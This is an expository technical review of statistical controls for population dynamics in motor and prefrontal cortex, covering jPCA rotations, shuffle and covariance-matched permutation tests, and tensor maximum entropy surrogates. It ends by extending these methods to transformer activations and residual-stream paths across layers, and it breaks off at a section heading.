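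Across nine datasets with 27 to 108 conditions each, the first jPCA plane captured 28 per cent of the variance on average. The plots cover 200 milliseconds and the fastest rotations ran at about 2.5 cycles a second, so each trace makes at most about half a turn. A random walk can produce an arc of that size, so the evidence for rotation is that dozens of conditions turn the same way around the same centre. Churchland and colleagues did not find this shared rotation in muscle recordings or in simulated neurons that followed the hand's velocity.

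### Inverting and swapping conditions

A sufficiently flexible fit might find rotations in any set of complicated responses. Pandarinath, Gilja and colleagues (2015), in *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements*, checked for this by repeating three shuffles from the 2012 study. They recorded from two people with ALS, a disease that progressively destroys motor neurons, as the participants moved a cursor to one of eight targets with an index finger. The first jPCA plane captured 61 per cent of the variance in one participant and 27 per cent in the other.

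All three shuffles work on the condition axis and keep the time steps in order. In the main one, Pandarinath and colleagues picked half the conditions at random for each electrode and inverted the movement-period activity around its starting value, so that a rise became an equal fall. Suppose two units trace a cosine and a sine, which together make an anticlockwise circle. Inverting one makes the path turn clockwise, while inverting both keeps it anticlockwise but moves its centre. Because each electrode has its own random half, about half the conditions in this example turn clockwise. Shuffling the recorded data this way made the rotations disappear from the plots. Across 300 shuffles, rotation also explained a much smaller share of the change in state in both participants.

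The other two shuffles test whether the state before movement predicts the phase of the rotation. The first inverts every condition on every electrode about its starting value. If x(t) circles the origin from a starting point x₀, the inverted path 2x₀ − x(t) circles the point 2x₀, so each condition has its own centre, which a single M with no constant term cannot describe. The second attaches the movement period of one condition to the pre-movement activity of another, using the same swap for all electrodes. Pandarinath and colleagues expected some rotation to remain after either shuffle, because the electrodes stay coordinated during the movement.

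So only the main shuffle tests for rotation itself, but its null hypothesis is weak. Under that hypothesis, each electrode has a complicated response unrelated to the others, and the random inversions remove most of the covariance across electrodes. As with the independent time shuffle, a rejection may mean only that some units are correlated. Pandarinath and colleagues also acknowledge that with few conditions, a rotation common to all of them is more likely to arise by chance.

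### A tuning model that also rotates

The simulated neurons in the 2012 study had no variation in their delays relative to the hand's movement. Real delays vary a great deal, with a standard deviation of about 70 milliseconds in one earlier dataset. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, put such delays into a simulation of 200 neurons and 13 reach directions. Leaving out noise and preparatory activity, neuron n in condition c follows

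r(t, n, c) = b(n, c) g(t − τₙ), with b(n, c) = ½[1 + cos(θ_c − θₙ)],

where g is a bell curve, τₙ is the neuron's delay, θ_c is the direction of the reach and θₙ is the neuron's preferred direction. No neuron influences any other, yet jPCA found clear rotations. The ratio of the two R² values was 0.79, compared with 0.77 for recordings from one of Churchland's monkeys. The resemblance was incomplete, since the first plane held 16 per cent of the variance in the simulation and 40 per cent in the monkey.

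The cause is small time offsets, which turn one signal into several components, as Kobak and colleagues found in prefrontal cortex. In Michaels and colleagues' simulations, rotation increased rapidly once the delays varied by more than the width of the bell curve.

A simple condition shuffle does not distinguish the tuning model from the monkey data. When Michaels and colleagues shuffled each neuron's time courses across conditions, independently of the other neurons, the rotations vanished in both. An analyst using this test would conclude that the simulated rotations, like the monkey's, were more than a by-product of individual neurons' responses.

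Under this formula, after jPCA subtracts the mean over conditions, the covariance between two neurons is the covariance of their b values across conditions, multiplied by a factor for the overlap of their bell curves. The shuffle leaves the delays that caused the rotation unchanged, but it makes the neurons' b values unrelated, so PCA no longer finds a few strong components shared by the population.

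Michaels and colleagues therefore designed a permutation test that restores the covariance:

1. For each neuron separately, reassign whole time courses to random conditions.
2. Exchange two conditions within a neuron, and keep the exchange only if it brings the covariance matrix across neurons closer to the original.
3. Continue, usually for many thousands of exchanges, until the matrix is 95 per cent similar to the original.
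4. Run jPCA on the result and record the ratio of R² values.

With 1,000 permuted datasets, the tuning model gave p = 0.71, so its rotation did not depend on the original pairing of responses. A simulated dynamical system and the monkey recordings both gave p < 0.001. The result was less clear for neurons tuned to position, acceleration and jerk as well as velocity (p = 0.09).

| Control | What it keeps | What it breaks |
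|---|---|---|
| Invert half the conditions, chosen separately for each unit | The complexity of each unit's response | Coordination across units during movement |
| Invert all conditions in all units | Coordination across units during movement | The link between the starting state and the phase |
| Swap movement periods, with the same swap for all units | Coordination across units during movement | The link between each condition's preparation and its movement |
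| Shuffle conditions separately for each unit | Each unit's time courses and peak times | The pairing of responses across units, and the covariance it produces |
| Covariance-matched permutation | The same time courses, and nearly all the covariance across units | The pairing of responses, as far as the covariance allows |

The p-values from the covariance-matched test are approximate for two reasons. The test accepts only exchanges that improve the match, whereas an exact permutation test draws arrangements at random, and the surrogates still match the covariance less closely than the data do. Reassuringly, tightening the threshold to 99 per cent removed the occasional small but significant effects in the tuning model and left the dynamical model's result unchanged.

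A non-significant result is harder to interpret. Michaels and colleagues note that a real dynamical system would fail their test if every reach used the same phase. The test also needed more than about 30 neurons and more than eight conditions to detect rotations in the monkey data. Pandarinath and colleagues had only eight conditions, so the test might well have missed a real rotation in their participants. The test also matches covariances only across neurons, whereas the later tensor maximum entropy test of the motor cortex data matches them across times and conditions too.

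### Neurons that fire in sequence

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, proposed a simpler explanation. They reanalysed 218 neurons and 108 conditions from one of the monkeys in the 2012 study and sorted the neurons by when their average response peaked. Such sorting produces a diagonal band of peaks even from random peak times, so the more important result is that roughly the same order held within individual conditions.

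They then averaged the early, middle and late thirds of the neurons and plotted the three averages against one another. The traces were curved and stayed curved after they shuffled conditions within each neuron, and so did the first three principal components. A condition shuffle doesn't change each neuron's usual peak time, so it cannot remove a sequence that most conditions share.

With its default settings, however, jPCA returned noise for the shuffled data. Lebedev and colleagues traced this to the subtraction of the mean across conditions. Suppose half the neurons follow a sine and the other half a cosine in every condition. The population rotates perfectly, but its activity is the same in every condition, so subtracting the mean leaves nothing to plot. Without the subtraction, jPCA produced circular trajectories for the shuffled recordings and for simulated neurons that fired in sequence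 with random amplitudes, but not for simulated neurons that all peaked together.

Lebedev and colleagues also brought the circles back with the subtraction still in place, by delaying half the conditions by 100 milliseconds. If s(t) is the shared response and δ is the delay, the subtraction leaves ½[s(t) − s(t − δ)] in the undelayed conditions and its negative in the delayed ones. These two paths lie on opposite sides of the origin and turn in the same direction, much as the trajectories for two opposite reaches would.

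Whether a condition shuffle abolishes the rotation therefore depends on a preprocessing step, which Lebedev and colleagues call arbitrary. They object that ẋ = Mx should describe the actual firing rates. There is one case in which the subtraction is exactly right. If the population follows ẋ = Mx + u(t), with the same input u(t) in every condition, then the mean x̄ obeys the same equation, and subtracting one from the other gives

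d(x − x̄)/dt = M(x − x̄).

The shared input cancels out and M is unchanged. This doesn't hold if the input differs between reaches, as sensory feedback would, or if the system is strongly nonlinear.

The curvature that survived the shuffle is mainly in the average response, while the 2012 claim concerns how conditions differ from that average. Lebedev and colleagues' result therefore does not refute the claim, but the delayed conditions show how it could be wrong. If neural activity starts earlier for some reaches than for others, part of the shared sequence remains in the differences. Churchland and colleagues aligned their recordings to movement onset, which reduces this problem only to the extent that the delay between neural and movement onset is consistent across reaches.

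Lebedev and colleagues also used linear regression to turn the recordings into a circle and a figure of eight. Both shapes reappeared in held-out conditions because responses are so similar across conditions. jPCA is more constrained than this regression because it can use only patterns in the top six components. Even so, reproducing a shape on held-out conditions is poor evidence that the brain uses it.

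### Travelling waves and the area a path encloses

In *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024) describe the sequence as a travelling wave. They number the neurons by peak time and give neuron j the activity exp(−((t − bj − a)/σ)²), where b is the interval between successive peaks, a is the wave's starting time and σ is its width. The covariance between two neurons then depends only on how far apart they are in the order. The covariance matrix therefore has constant diagonals, like that of smooth signals across time, and its eigenvectors are also approximately sinusoidal.

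Kuzmina and colleagues conclude that a travelling wave is sufficient but not necessary for a rotation in a single condition. For many conditions to rotate together, their mean activity must also differ enough relative to the variation in wave amplitude within each condition.

They measure the rotation with a gyration number, which requires neither PCA nor a fitted M. They first compute a matrix G, the sum of ẋxᵀ over all time steps and conditions. The gyration number consists of the real and imaginary parts of G's leading pair of eigenvalues, each divided by the total magnitude of all the eigenvalues. For finely sampled paths, the skew-symmetric part of G gives the signed area the paths sweep out in each pair of neurons' plane, and the symmetric part depends only on where the paths start and end. A large imaginary part therefore indicates that the paths sweep area in a consistent direction,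 whatever produces them.

In 59 recordings from five datasets, most of those that other researchers had called rotational had a larger imaginary part than real part. Shuffled versions of the 2012 data scored low on rotation. Kuzmina and colleagues argue that shuffles are a poor test of importance because they simply add variation within conditions, which raises the dimensionality of the data.

Kuzmina and colleagues fitted the wave model's parameters separately to each neuron in each condition, so a good fit shows that individual responses look roughly like a single bump. A good fit does not require the bumps to keep their order from one reach to another, as the sequence explanation does, so it is weaker evidence for that explanation than it might seem.

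### Whether the rotation is real and what produces it

The two sides disagree less about whether the rotation is in the data than about its relevance to mechanism. Kuzmina and colleagues, who doubt that it has much to do with mechanism, still conclude that it is not an artefact of jPCA. The monkey data passed Michaels and colleagues' covariance-matched test. jPCA also does not find strong rotations in every recording. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* used it to reproduce the rotations for reaching, but found them weak or absent when monkeys grasped objects. Preprocessing can still determine the result in borderline cases. When Kuzmina and colleagues widened the smoothing kernel from 10 to 20 milliseconds in somatosensory recordings from the grasping dataset, the change altered whether rotations were present.

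It is much less settled whether the rotation reveals a dynamical system that generates movement. Vyas, Golub and colleagues defended that interpretation in a 2020 review, *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*. According to *Rotational dynamics versus sequence-like responses*, a rejoinder from Lebedev's group, they argued that real neurons' responses vary widely in timing and shape between reaches, so rotations built from fixed sequences would be a different phenomenon. The 2012 study supports the point about variety, since the correlation between a neuron's tuning during preparation and its tuning during movement was close to zero on average. The rejoinder answers that many neurons do keep the same response timing and shape across arm movements.

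A dynamical system can generate a perfectly consistent sequence, so observing one would not be evidence against such a system. A recurrent neural network, in which units feed back into one another, is a dynamical system by construction. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* reports strong rotations in such a network after training and describes them as a by-product of units becoming active in sequence. Michaels and colleagues trained another recurrent network to produce the velocities of 13 reaches, and its rotations passed their covariance-matched test, as the monkey's rotations had.

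Churchland and colleagues also argued that rotations are useful for building muscle commands. They fitted the activity of a shoulder muscle as the sum of two rotations, at 2.8 and 0.3 cycles a second, and the fits correlated with the recordings at 0.97 to 0.99. This makes it plausible that motor cortex drives muscles in this way, though they note that it need not imply direct control.

The rotation could also arise partly outside motor cortex. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* describes monkeys that held a posture while a sudden load pushed the arm. Rotations appeared in both motor and somatosensory cortex, and also in artificial networks that controlled a model arm and received sensory feedback from it, even without recurrent connections. In the networks without those connections, feedback from the arm was enough to sustain a rotation, and shuffling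 the recorded activity could not have distinguished it from one generated within the network.

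## Tensor maximum entropy surrogates for recordings from prefrontal and motor cortex

Michaels and colleagues' permutation test kept most of the covariance across neurons but let the similarities between conditions change. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, developed a null model that can match covariances across times, neurons and conditions simultaneously. They wanted to know whether findings such as the rotations in motor cortex are discoveries about a population or expected by-products of simpler features of the data.

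A simulated population that oscillates illustrates the problem. A linear rule, ẋ = Mx, fits its activity with R² = 0.87. The same fit gives 0.09 for a shuffled example and 0.65 for an artificial example that keeps the simple features of the data. Comparison with the shuffle makes the oscillator look like a clear finding, even though three quarters of the original R² can be reached without it. Whether 0.87 is still unusual depends on how much R² varies across artificial datasets, and measuring that requires a way to generate many of them.

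### Covariances across times, neurons and conditions

The simple features are means and covariances, which the analyst computes from the array X(t, n, c) of firing rates. The analyst first averages the array at each time, for each neuron and for each condition, and subtracts these marginal means. The covariance across times is then

Σ_T(s, t) = Σₙ Σ_c X(s, n, c) X(t, n, c),

up to a constant factor. It measures how similar the population's activity is at two moments, summed over every neuron and condition. Σ_N does the same for pairs of neurons and Σ_C for pairs of conditions. Li (2018), in *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, a commentary on the method, relates the three to familiar properties of recordings: the temporal correlation of firing rates, the signal correlations between neurons, and the tuning of single neurons.

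Many distributions have the same three covariance matrices, and some of them contain further structure. The maximum entropy principle selects the one whose probability is most spread out. Savin and Tkačik describe the principle as a general recipe for constructing surrogate ensembles in *Maximum entropy models as a tool for building precise neural controls*. When the constraints involve only means and covariances, the maximum entropy distribution is Gaussian. The method is called tensor maximum entropy (TME) because it applies the principle to a tensor, which is an array with several axes.

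### How the algorithm sets the variances

The algorithm works with patterns instead of individual entries of the array:

1. Subtract the marginal means and compute Σ_T, Σ_N and Σ_C.
2. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of each matrix. Call the eigenvalues sT(i), sN(j) and sC(k).
3. Multiply one eigenvector from each matrix to form a product pattern, uᵢ(t) vⱼ(n) w_k(c). There are T × N × C such patterns, and together they can build any dataset of this size.
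4. Give each product pattern an independent Gaussian amplitude with mean zero and variance 1 / (2[λT(i) + λN(j) + λC(k)]).
5. Choose the numbers λ so that the variances add up to the recorded eigenvalues.
6. Draw the amplitudes, add up the patterns and restore the means.

The λs are Lagrange multipliers, one for each eigenvalue that the surrogates must match. Maximising entropy under these constraints gives a probability density proportional to exp(−Σ[λT(i) + λN(j) + λC(k)]z²), where z is the amplitude of a pattern and the sum runs over all patterns. A Gaussian with variance v has a density proportional to exp(−z²/2v), so each pattern's amplitude has variance 1/(2[λT(i) + λN(j) + λC(k)]).

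For the first time pattern, step 5 requires

Σⱼ Σ_k 1 / (2[λT(1) + λN(j) + λC(k)]) = sT(1).

Every other pattern in each of the three matrices has an equation of the same kind. This gives T + N + C equations, which an optimiser can solve by minimising

F = Σ λT(i) sT(i) + Σ λN(j) sN(j) + Σ λC(k) sC(k) − ½ Σ log[λT(i) + λN(j) + λC(k)],

where the last sum runs over all product patterns. Setting the slope of F with respect to λT(1) to zero returns the equation above. F is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The individual multipliers are not unique, since adding a constant to every λT and subtracting it from every λN leaves all the variances unchanged.

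### A 2 × 2 × 2 example

In an example with two time points, two neurons and two conditions, the covariance matrices are diagonal, so each product pattern is a single cell of the array. The multipliers are 1 and 2 along each axis.

| Sum of the three multipliers | Number of cells | Variance of each cell |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 5 | 3 | 1/10 = 0.100 |
| 6 | 1 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 |

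The first time point has a multiplier of 1. Its four cells have sums of 3, 4, 4 and 5, so its eigenvalue is 1/6 + 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/10, or about 0.517. The second time point's cells have sums of 4, 5, 5 and 6, so its eigenvalue is 1/8 + 1/10 + 1/10 + 1/12, or about 0.408. By symmetry, the neurons and conditions have the same pair of eigenvalues. In practice, the analyst measures the eigenvalues in the data, here 0.517 and 0.408, and the optimiser finds the multipliers that produce them.

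These eigenvalues don't determine the eight variances. A different Gaussian, whose variances are products of one factor per axis, has the same eigenvalues, but its variance is 0.161 in the first cell and 0.080 in the last. Its entropy is lower, though only by about 0.001 nats, so the maximum entropy rule excludes it.

The surrogates match the covariances only on average. In this example, the sum of squares at the first time has a mean of 0.517 and a standard deviation of 0.37 across surrogates. This scatter is much smaller for a large recording whose variance is spread over many patterns, but it stays large if a few patterns dominate.

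### Sampling a full recording

A general Gaussian model would be unusable at the scale of a real experiment. With 218 neurons, 108 reaches and 40 time steps, the array has 941,760 entries. Their full covariance matrix would have about 890 billion entries and take up 7 terabytes. The model would also have far more parameters than one dataset could determine.

TME needs only 366 multipliers and the eigenvectors of three small matrices. The eigenvectors of the full covariance matrix are the product patterns, so their matrix is a Kronecker product, U_C ⊗ U_N ⊗ U_T, in which every entry of one matrix multiplies a whole copy of the next. The computer doesn't have to build this product. It draws 941,760 independent Gaussian numbers, scales each by its standard deviation, and applies U_C, U_N and U_T one axis at a time. This takes roughly 345 million multiplications per surrogate, which a laptop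 can do easily.

Elsayed and Cunningham offer a second method, corrected Fisher randomisation. As Li describes it, the method shuffles the recorded responses and then applies a weight matrix to them. An optimiser chooses the weights to bring the three covariance matrices as close as possible to the originals. Without this correction, the procedure would be an ordinary shuffle, which destroys the covariances along with the structure under test.

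The two methods have complementary weaknesses. Corrected Fisher randomisation needs a new optimisation for every surrogate and matches the covariances only approximately. Li adds that it may carry extra information from the data into the null. TME needs only one optimisation to produce any number of surrogates, but their values are Gaussian, so they can include negative firing rates for neurons that rarely fire. A result that holds against both kinds of surrogate is less likely to be an artefact of either method's weaknesses.

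### Surrogate types T, TN and TNC

The analyst can also leave out some of the constraints. Elsayed and Cunningham use three types of surrogate, each named after the axes whose means and covariances it matches.

| Type | Covariances matched | What a rejection excludes as a full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| T | Times | Smoothness and drift |
| TN | Times and neurons | Smoothness and drift in correlated neurons |
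| TNC | Times, neurons and conditions | All of these, together with similarities between conditions |

In the 2 × 2 × 2 example, a type T surrogate would give all four entries at the first time a variance of 0.129 and all four at the second time a variance of 0.102. At each time, the variance would no longer differ between neurons or between conditions.

Even type T avoids phase randomisation's problem with drift. Σ_T is a full matrix of similarities between moments, so it does not assume that the statistics stay the same throughout the recording. For a high-dimensional random walk, each entry of Σ_T is close to the number of steps the two moments share. The surrogates are then also random walks, with the same parabolic arc and about 61 per cent of the variance on the first axis, so the test would correctly show nothing unusual about the walk's shape.

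Li suggests that the method's larger contribution may be its ability to decompose a result. If a statistic exceeds type T surrogates but not type TN, correlations between neurons are enough to explain the excess. If it exceeds TN but not TNC, similarities between conditions are enough. Analysts can also use other combinations, such as neurons and conditions without times.

### What happens to a rotation

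TME surrogates lose any consistent lag between neurons, apart from lags already present in the means. In the covariance of a TME surrogate, each time pattern enters as uᵢ(t) uᵢ(t′), which doesn't change when t and t′ are swapped, so neuron A has no tendency to lead neuron B. Phase randomisation with shared phases keeps such lags.

An individual surrogate can still rotate by chance. Suppose two neurons trace a cosine and a sine during one reach, and the negatives of both during the opposite reach. Both paths are circles that turn anticlockwise. Because one condition is the negative of the other, Σ_C has only one pattern, and each type TNC surrogate consists of a random path and its negative. The random path is an ellipse that turns anticlockwise in half the surrogates and clockwise in the other half. A linear rule fits any such ellipse perfectly, so R² is 1 for the data and every surrogate,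 and the test has no power to detect the rotation.

In type TN surrogates of the same data, each reach would get its own random ellipse. With dozens of reaches, about half the ellipses would turn each way, so a single matrix M could not fit them all. TNC surrogates are a stricter control because similar conditions share their accidental rotations. This is a plausible reason why the artificial example in Elsayed and Cunningham's illustration scored as high as 0.65. The choice of statistic also matters, because R² does not distinguish anticlockwise ellipses from clockwise ones, whereas a measure of rotation direction would.

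A consistent lag also appears when neurons respond with different delays or fire in a fixed sequence. TME surrogates remove such lags, so a result that exceeds the surrogates does not rule out tuning or sequential firing as explanations of the motor cortex rotations. Michaels and colleagues' permutation addresses the tuning explanation more directly because it keeps every neuron's recorded time courses, including their delays.

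### Readouts of stimulus and decision in prefrontal cortex

Elsayed and Cunningham first applied tensor maximum entropy surrogates to prefrontal recordings from monkeys that felt two vibrations in turn and reported which had the higher frequency. Researchers had argued that the neural population carries the stimulus and the decision in separate readouts, which are weighted sums of the neurons' firing rates. Kobak and colleagues' demixed PCA is one way to find the weights. A good readout separates the values of one variable, either the stimulus frequency or the monkey's choice, regardless of the other.

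With hundreds of neurons and only a few conditions, an algorithm can find readout weights that separate almost anything. The test therefore has to repeat the search for these weights on every surrogate.

The decision readout exceeded the surrogates, but the stimulus readout did not. The p-values for the stimulus were between 0.28 and 0.72, meaning that roughly a quarter to three quarters of the surrogates did at least as well as the recorded neurons on that readout.

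Prefrontal cortex can still carry information about the stimulus despite this result. If similar frequencies evoke similar responses, Σ_C includes that similarity, and one of the leading patterns in Σ_C will arrange the conditions by frequency. TNC surrogates assign the same pattern to random combinations of neurons, so they contain a stimulus readout too. The non-significant result indicates that these correlations are enough to account for the recorded readout.

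The decision result shows that the three covariance matrices are not enough to explain that readout, but the explanation may simply be the timing of the task. Σ_C describes which conditions resemble each other, and Σ_T describes which moments do, but neither specifies when conditions differ. A monkey cannot choose correctly before it feels the second vibration. If the analysed period includes earlier moments, the task restricts the decision signal to the late part of the trial, and the surrogates do not preserve that restriction. An analyst could check this by generating separate surrogates from only the period after the second vibration.

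### Linear dynamics in motor cortex

The second application returned to the reaching data and measured how well a linear dynamical rule fits the population's activity. The rule fit the recordings better than it fit the type T, TN or TNC surrogates. The TNC result is the most informative because it shows that smooth responses, correlated neurons and similar reaches do not fully explain the quality of the fit.

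Elsayed and Cunningham report p < 0.001 from 100 surrogates. Ranking the data among 100 surrogates cannot give a p-value below 1/101, or about 0.01, and a value below 0.001 would take at least 1,000 surrogates. There are two usual ways to get a smaller number. One is to divide the number of surrogates at least as extreme as the data by the total number of surrogates, which gives zero when no surrogate is that extreme. Phipson and Smyth warn against this error. The other is to fit a curve to the 100 surrogate values and calculate the p-value from its tail. This can give any small number, but the result depends on the shape of the curve where there are no surrogates.

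The ranks alone therefore support p ≈ 0.01. The conclusion still holds at the usual threshold of 0.05. One fit supplies any number of TME surrogates, so drawing 1,000 or 10,000 to check the stronger claim would take little extra work.

The surrogates can also contain rotations even when the data differ from them significantly. Li points out that a supplementary plot in the 2017 paper shows rotations in the TNC surrogates, though the recorded data have a stronger attractor. Li also notes that a dynamical model of motor cortex resembled the surrogates as closely as it did the data. On this reading, correlations between neurons and between conditions account for much of the visible rotation, and the test detects what remains.

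### Whether the simple features are simple

Li's observation leads to an objection to the whole approach. In an oscillating circuit, one group of neurons excites a second group while suppressing itself, and these interactions produce correlations between the neurons. A null model that preserves the correlations therefore preserves part of the dynamics it was supposed to remove.

The covariance across conditions shows how far this can go. Suppose that each reach c starts from a state x₀(c) and then rotates, so that its state after time t is R(t)x₀(c), where R(t) is a rotation matrix. Rotations do not change lengths or angles, so the inner product between the states of two reaches is the same at every moment. Leaving aside the subtraction of the means, this gives

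Σ_C(c, c′) = T x₀(c)ᵀx₀(c′).

For a pure rotation, the "simple" similarity between two conditions is the similarity of their starting states. On the dynamical view, preparation for a reach sets those starting states.

*Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* identified the axis along which each of several datasets was simplest, meaning that it had the fewest degrees of freedom. All the datasets from primary visual cortex were simplest across neurons, and all those from primary motor cortex were simplest across conditions.

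Idealised linear models suggest why. If neurons respond to a few external variables, each neuron's activity is a mixture of the same few signals, so the neurons resemble each other. If a linear dynamical system generates the activity, every condition follows the same rule from its own starting state. If those states span only a few independent directions, each condition's whole response is a mixture of a few basic responses, so the conditions resemble each other. Among the existing models of motor cortex examined in the paper, only the dynamical ones had the tensor structure seen in the recordings.

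This makes a non-significant result against TNC surrogates ambiguous, because a real dynamical system could fail the test if the surrogates retained too much of its dynamics. The objection is weaker for a significant result, such as the one for motor cortex, because the data exceeded a control that may already have contained some of the effect.

Elsayed and Cunningham acknowledge that their concerns about population findings rest on a subjective assumption that the simpler features come first, and that some researchers give primacy to the population structure instead. Their practical answer is that doubts about population-level results had become widespread, and the debate could not be settled without a rigorous way to evaluate how novel those results are. Li takes a middle position, that the correlations contribute a great deal to the rotations but do not make them less significant as a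 hallmark of a dynamical system.

The test can therefore measure how much of a result goes beyond the chosen correlations, but it cannot show whether the correlations cause the dynamics or the reverse. Changing the system and observing what follows is a more direct way to find out, and this is much easier in artificial networks than in brains.

### A recurrent network that controls a robot arm

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, applied TME surrogates to an artificial network. They built a flexible robot arm with artificial muscles and used reinforcement learning to train the network to control it, with rewards for reaching targets. The network has a linear input layer, a recurrent layer of 512 units and a linear output layer that sets the electric current for each muscle. After training in a simulator, it moved the physical arm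 with a mean error below 5 millimetres.

Chen and colleagues recorded the 512 units during ten reaches to different targets and searched for rotations with jPCA. In the leading plane, the angle between the state and its rate of change was close to 90 degrees, as it would be for a rotation. The R² of the rotational fit was significantly higher than for TME surrogates that preserved the data's covariance structure.

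Chen and colleagues also used the surrogates to check a canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of neural activity that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of movement variables. With 512 units, this analysis can easily find strong correlations by chance. It found a few during preparation and a few during movement, but the weights from one period did not give strong correlations in the other. They report that the surrogates did not reproduce this structure.

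The first result shows that training produced stronger rotations than expected from these correlations alone. It doesn't show whether the controller has dynamics, since every recurrent network does. Ten reaches is also a small number, barely above the minimum that Michaels and colleagues' test needed.

The study found rotations in the recurrent layer but not in the input layer or the muscle commands. They were much weaker in a feedforward network, which has no connections from a layer back to itself and also controlled the arm less accurately. Stable rotations emerged after about 2,000 training episodes, around when the arm began to reach its targets accurately. This timing suggests a link between rotations and accurate reaching, but learning changes many things at once, including the sparsity of the activity and the separation between preparation and movement.

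Chen and colleagues went beyond surrogate tests by intervening on the network's activity. They reconstructed it from the strongest rotational axis alone and sent the resulting commands to the arm, which moved at nearly 90 degrees to the direction of the reach. They interpret this movement as a correction to the arm's course. The rotational directions accounted for less than 15 per cent of the variance, and the signal that drove the arm towards the target lay mostly in other directions.

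They also cut the output connections of the units that contributed most to the rotation, which increased reaching errors more than random cuts did. This is good evidence that the arm's accuracy depends on those units, but weaker evidence that the rotation itself matters, because each unit also carries other signals. The cuts also left the recurrent connections in place, so they changed what reached the muscles without directly stopping the rotation.

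### Positions, units and prompts in a transformer

A transformer has no recurrent layer, but its activations can fill the same kind of array. The points below are inferences from how TME works, not published results. For one layer of a language model, the axes would be token positions, units and prompts. With 60 positions, 4,096 units and 200 prompts, the array holds about 49 million values. TME would need 4,356 multipliers and roughly 200 billion multiplications per surrogate, which is manageable on a modern processor. *Python implementation of Tensor Maximum Entropy (TME)* provides an installable port of the original MATLAB code that accepts a three-way array of this kind.

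The first difficulty is that positions in ordinary text don't correspond across prompts. In the reaching data, time is measured from the onset of movement in every condition. In text, position 17 may be a verb in one prompt and a comma in another, so a covariance between positions 17 and 18 averages over unrelated events. The constraint is more meaningful for templated prompts, which have the same kind of word at each position. But these prompts often produce similar activations, and when conditions are too similar, the surrogates share the conditions' accidental structure and the test loses power. A useful set of prompts would have the same kind of word at each position but varied content.

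Prompts also differ in length, and TME needs a complete array. The analyst has three main options:

- Cut every prompt to the length of the shortest. In a model where each token can attend only to earlier ones, this leaves the remaining activations unchanged, but it discards the ends of the longer paths.
- Pad the short prompts. If the padding is a constant vector, its similarity to itself enters all three covariance matrices, and the surrogates spread it into positions that held real text.
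- Stretch every path to a common length by interpolation. This smooths the data, much as a filter smooths spikes, and it changes the distance between neighbouring points by a different factor for each prompt.

A path over layers avoids this difficulty, because every prompt passes through the same number of layers.

A second difficulty is that some language models have massive activations, a few values far larger than the rest, often at the first position. Suppose one unit has a value of 1,000 there in every prompt, while the other values have a typical size of 1. This value contributes about 80 per cent of the squared activation in a 60-token prompt. Subtracting the marginal means hardly reduces it, because it is specific to one combination of position and unit.

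TME would treat this constant as a random amplitude with a standard deviation near 1,000. It would change sign in half the surrogates and shrink to less than a tenth of its original size in about 8 per cent of them. The variance explained by the first PCA axis would then vary greatly between surrogates for reasons unrelated to the question, so the real value would rarely stand out. Removing the first position would help if the outliers occur only there. The analyst could also subtract the mean over prompts for each combination of position and unit, as jPCA does with conditions. This removes anything identical in every prompt, but the test then applies only to differences between prompts.

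The third difficulty is that activations need not be Gaussian, even without extreme outliers. Some layers produce only non-negative values, and others have many values near zero and a few large ones. A Gaussian surrogate with the same covariances will have different proportions of small and large steps. A statistic sensitive to large steps, such as the maximum curvature of the path, could therefore reject the null even if token order contributed nothing.

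Replacing each unit's surrogate values with its recorded ones in rank order, as IAAFT does for single signals, would restore the unit's distribution but disturb the covariances. Alternating this step with one that restores the covariances might bring both close to the data, but would not guarantee an exact match. Corrected Fisher randomisation is another candidate because it builds surrogates from recorded values, but its weighted sums mix the units and so also change their distributions.

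Before using any of these variants on a language model, an analyst could test them on artificial activations with the same outliers and prompt lengths but no structure beyond the three covariances. At a threshold of 0.05, a sound procedure should reject the null hypothesis for about 5 per cent of these datasets. If it rejected many more, a significant result from the real model would be weak evidence that its trajectories have structure beyond those covariances.

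## Paths across the layers of a language model, tested by shuffling the layers

Every prompt passes through the layers of a language model in the same order, so researchers can treat depth as time and plot one activation vector per layer. They often shuffle the layers as a control for these paths. This is a weak test for a transformer, because each layer's output contains the output of the layers before it.

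### Why neighbouring layers resemble each other

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) gives the standard equation for the residual stream after layer k:

h(k) = h(k − 1) + F_k(Norm(h(k − 1))).

F_k stands for the layer's attention step and its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feedforward network. Norm rescales the stream before the layer processes it.

The equation has the same form as Euler's method for numerically solving a differential equation, in which the new state is the old state plus a small change that depends on the old state. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) cites this resemblance as the reason for treating depth as time. The analogy is loose because each layer has its own weights, so two paths that reach the same point at different depths can move on in different directions.

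The stream changes gradually unless the layers' updates are large. If an update is perpendicular to the stream and a third as long, the cosine similarity between the old and new streams is 0.95. If the stream is the sum of k unrelated updates of equal length, its similarity to the stream after one more such update is √(k/(k + 1)). This similarity is 0.82 after 2 updates, 0.95 after 10 and 0.99 after 50, so it rises with depth even when the updates are unrelated.

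Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the model and recorded the last token's residual stream before the attention step and before the MLP in each of the 32 layers. This gives 64 points of 4,096 units each. The correlation between a unit's values at consecutive points was above 0.8 from the start and rose with depth.

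They call this continuity unexpected because the residual stream has no privileged basis, so its individual coordinates need not mean anything. But every layer adds its output in the same coordinates, so a unit's value carries over from one layer to the next even if the unit has no meaning.

### Rotations in the plane of activation against change

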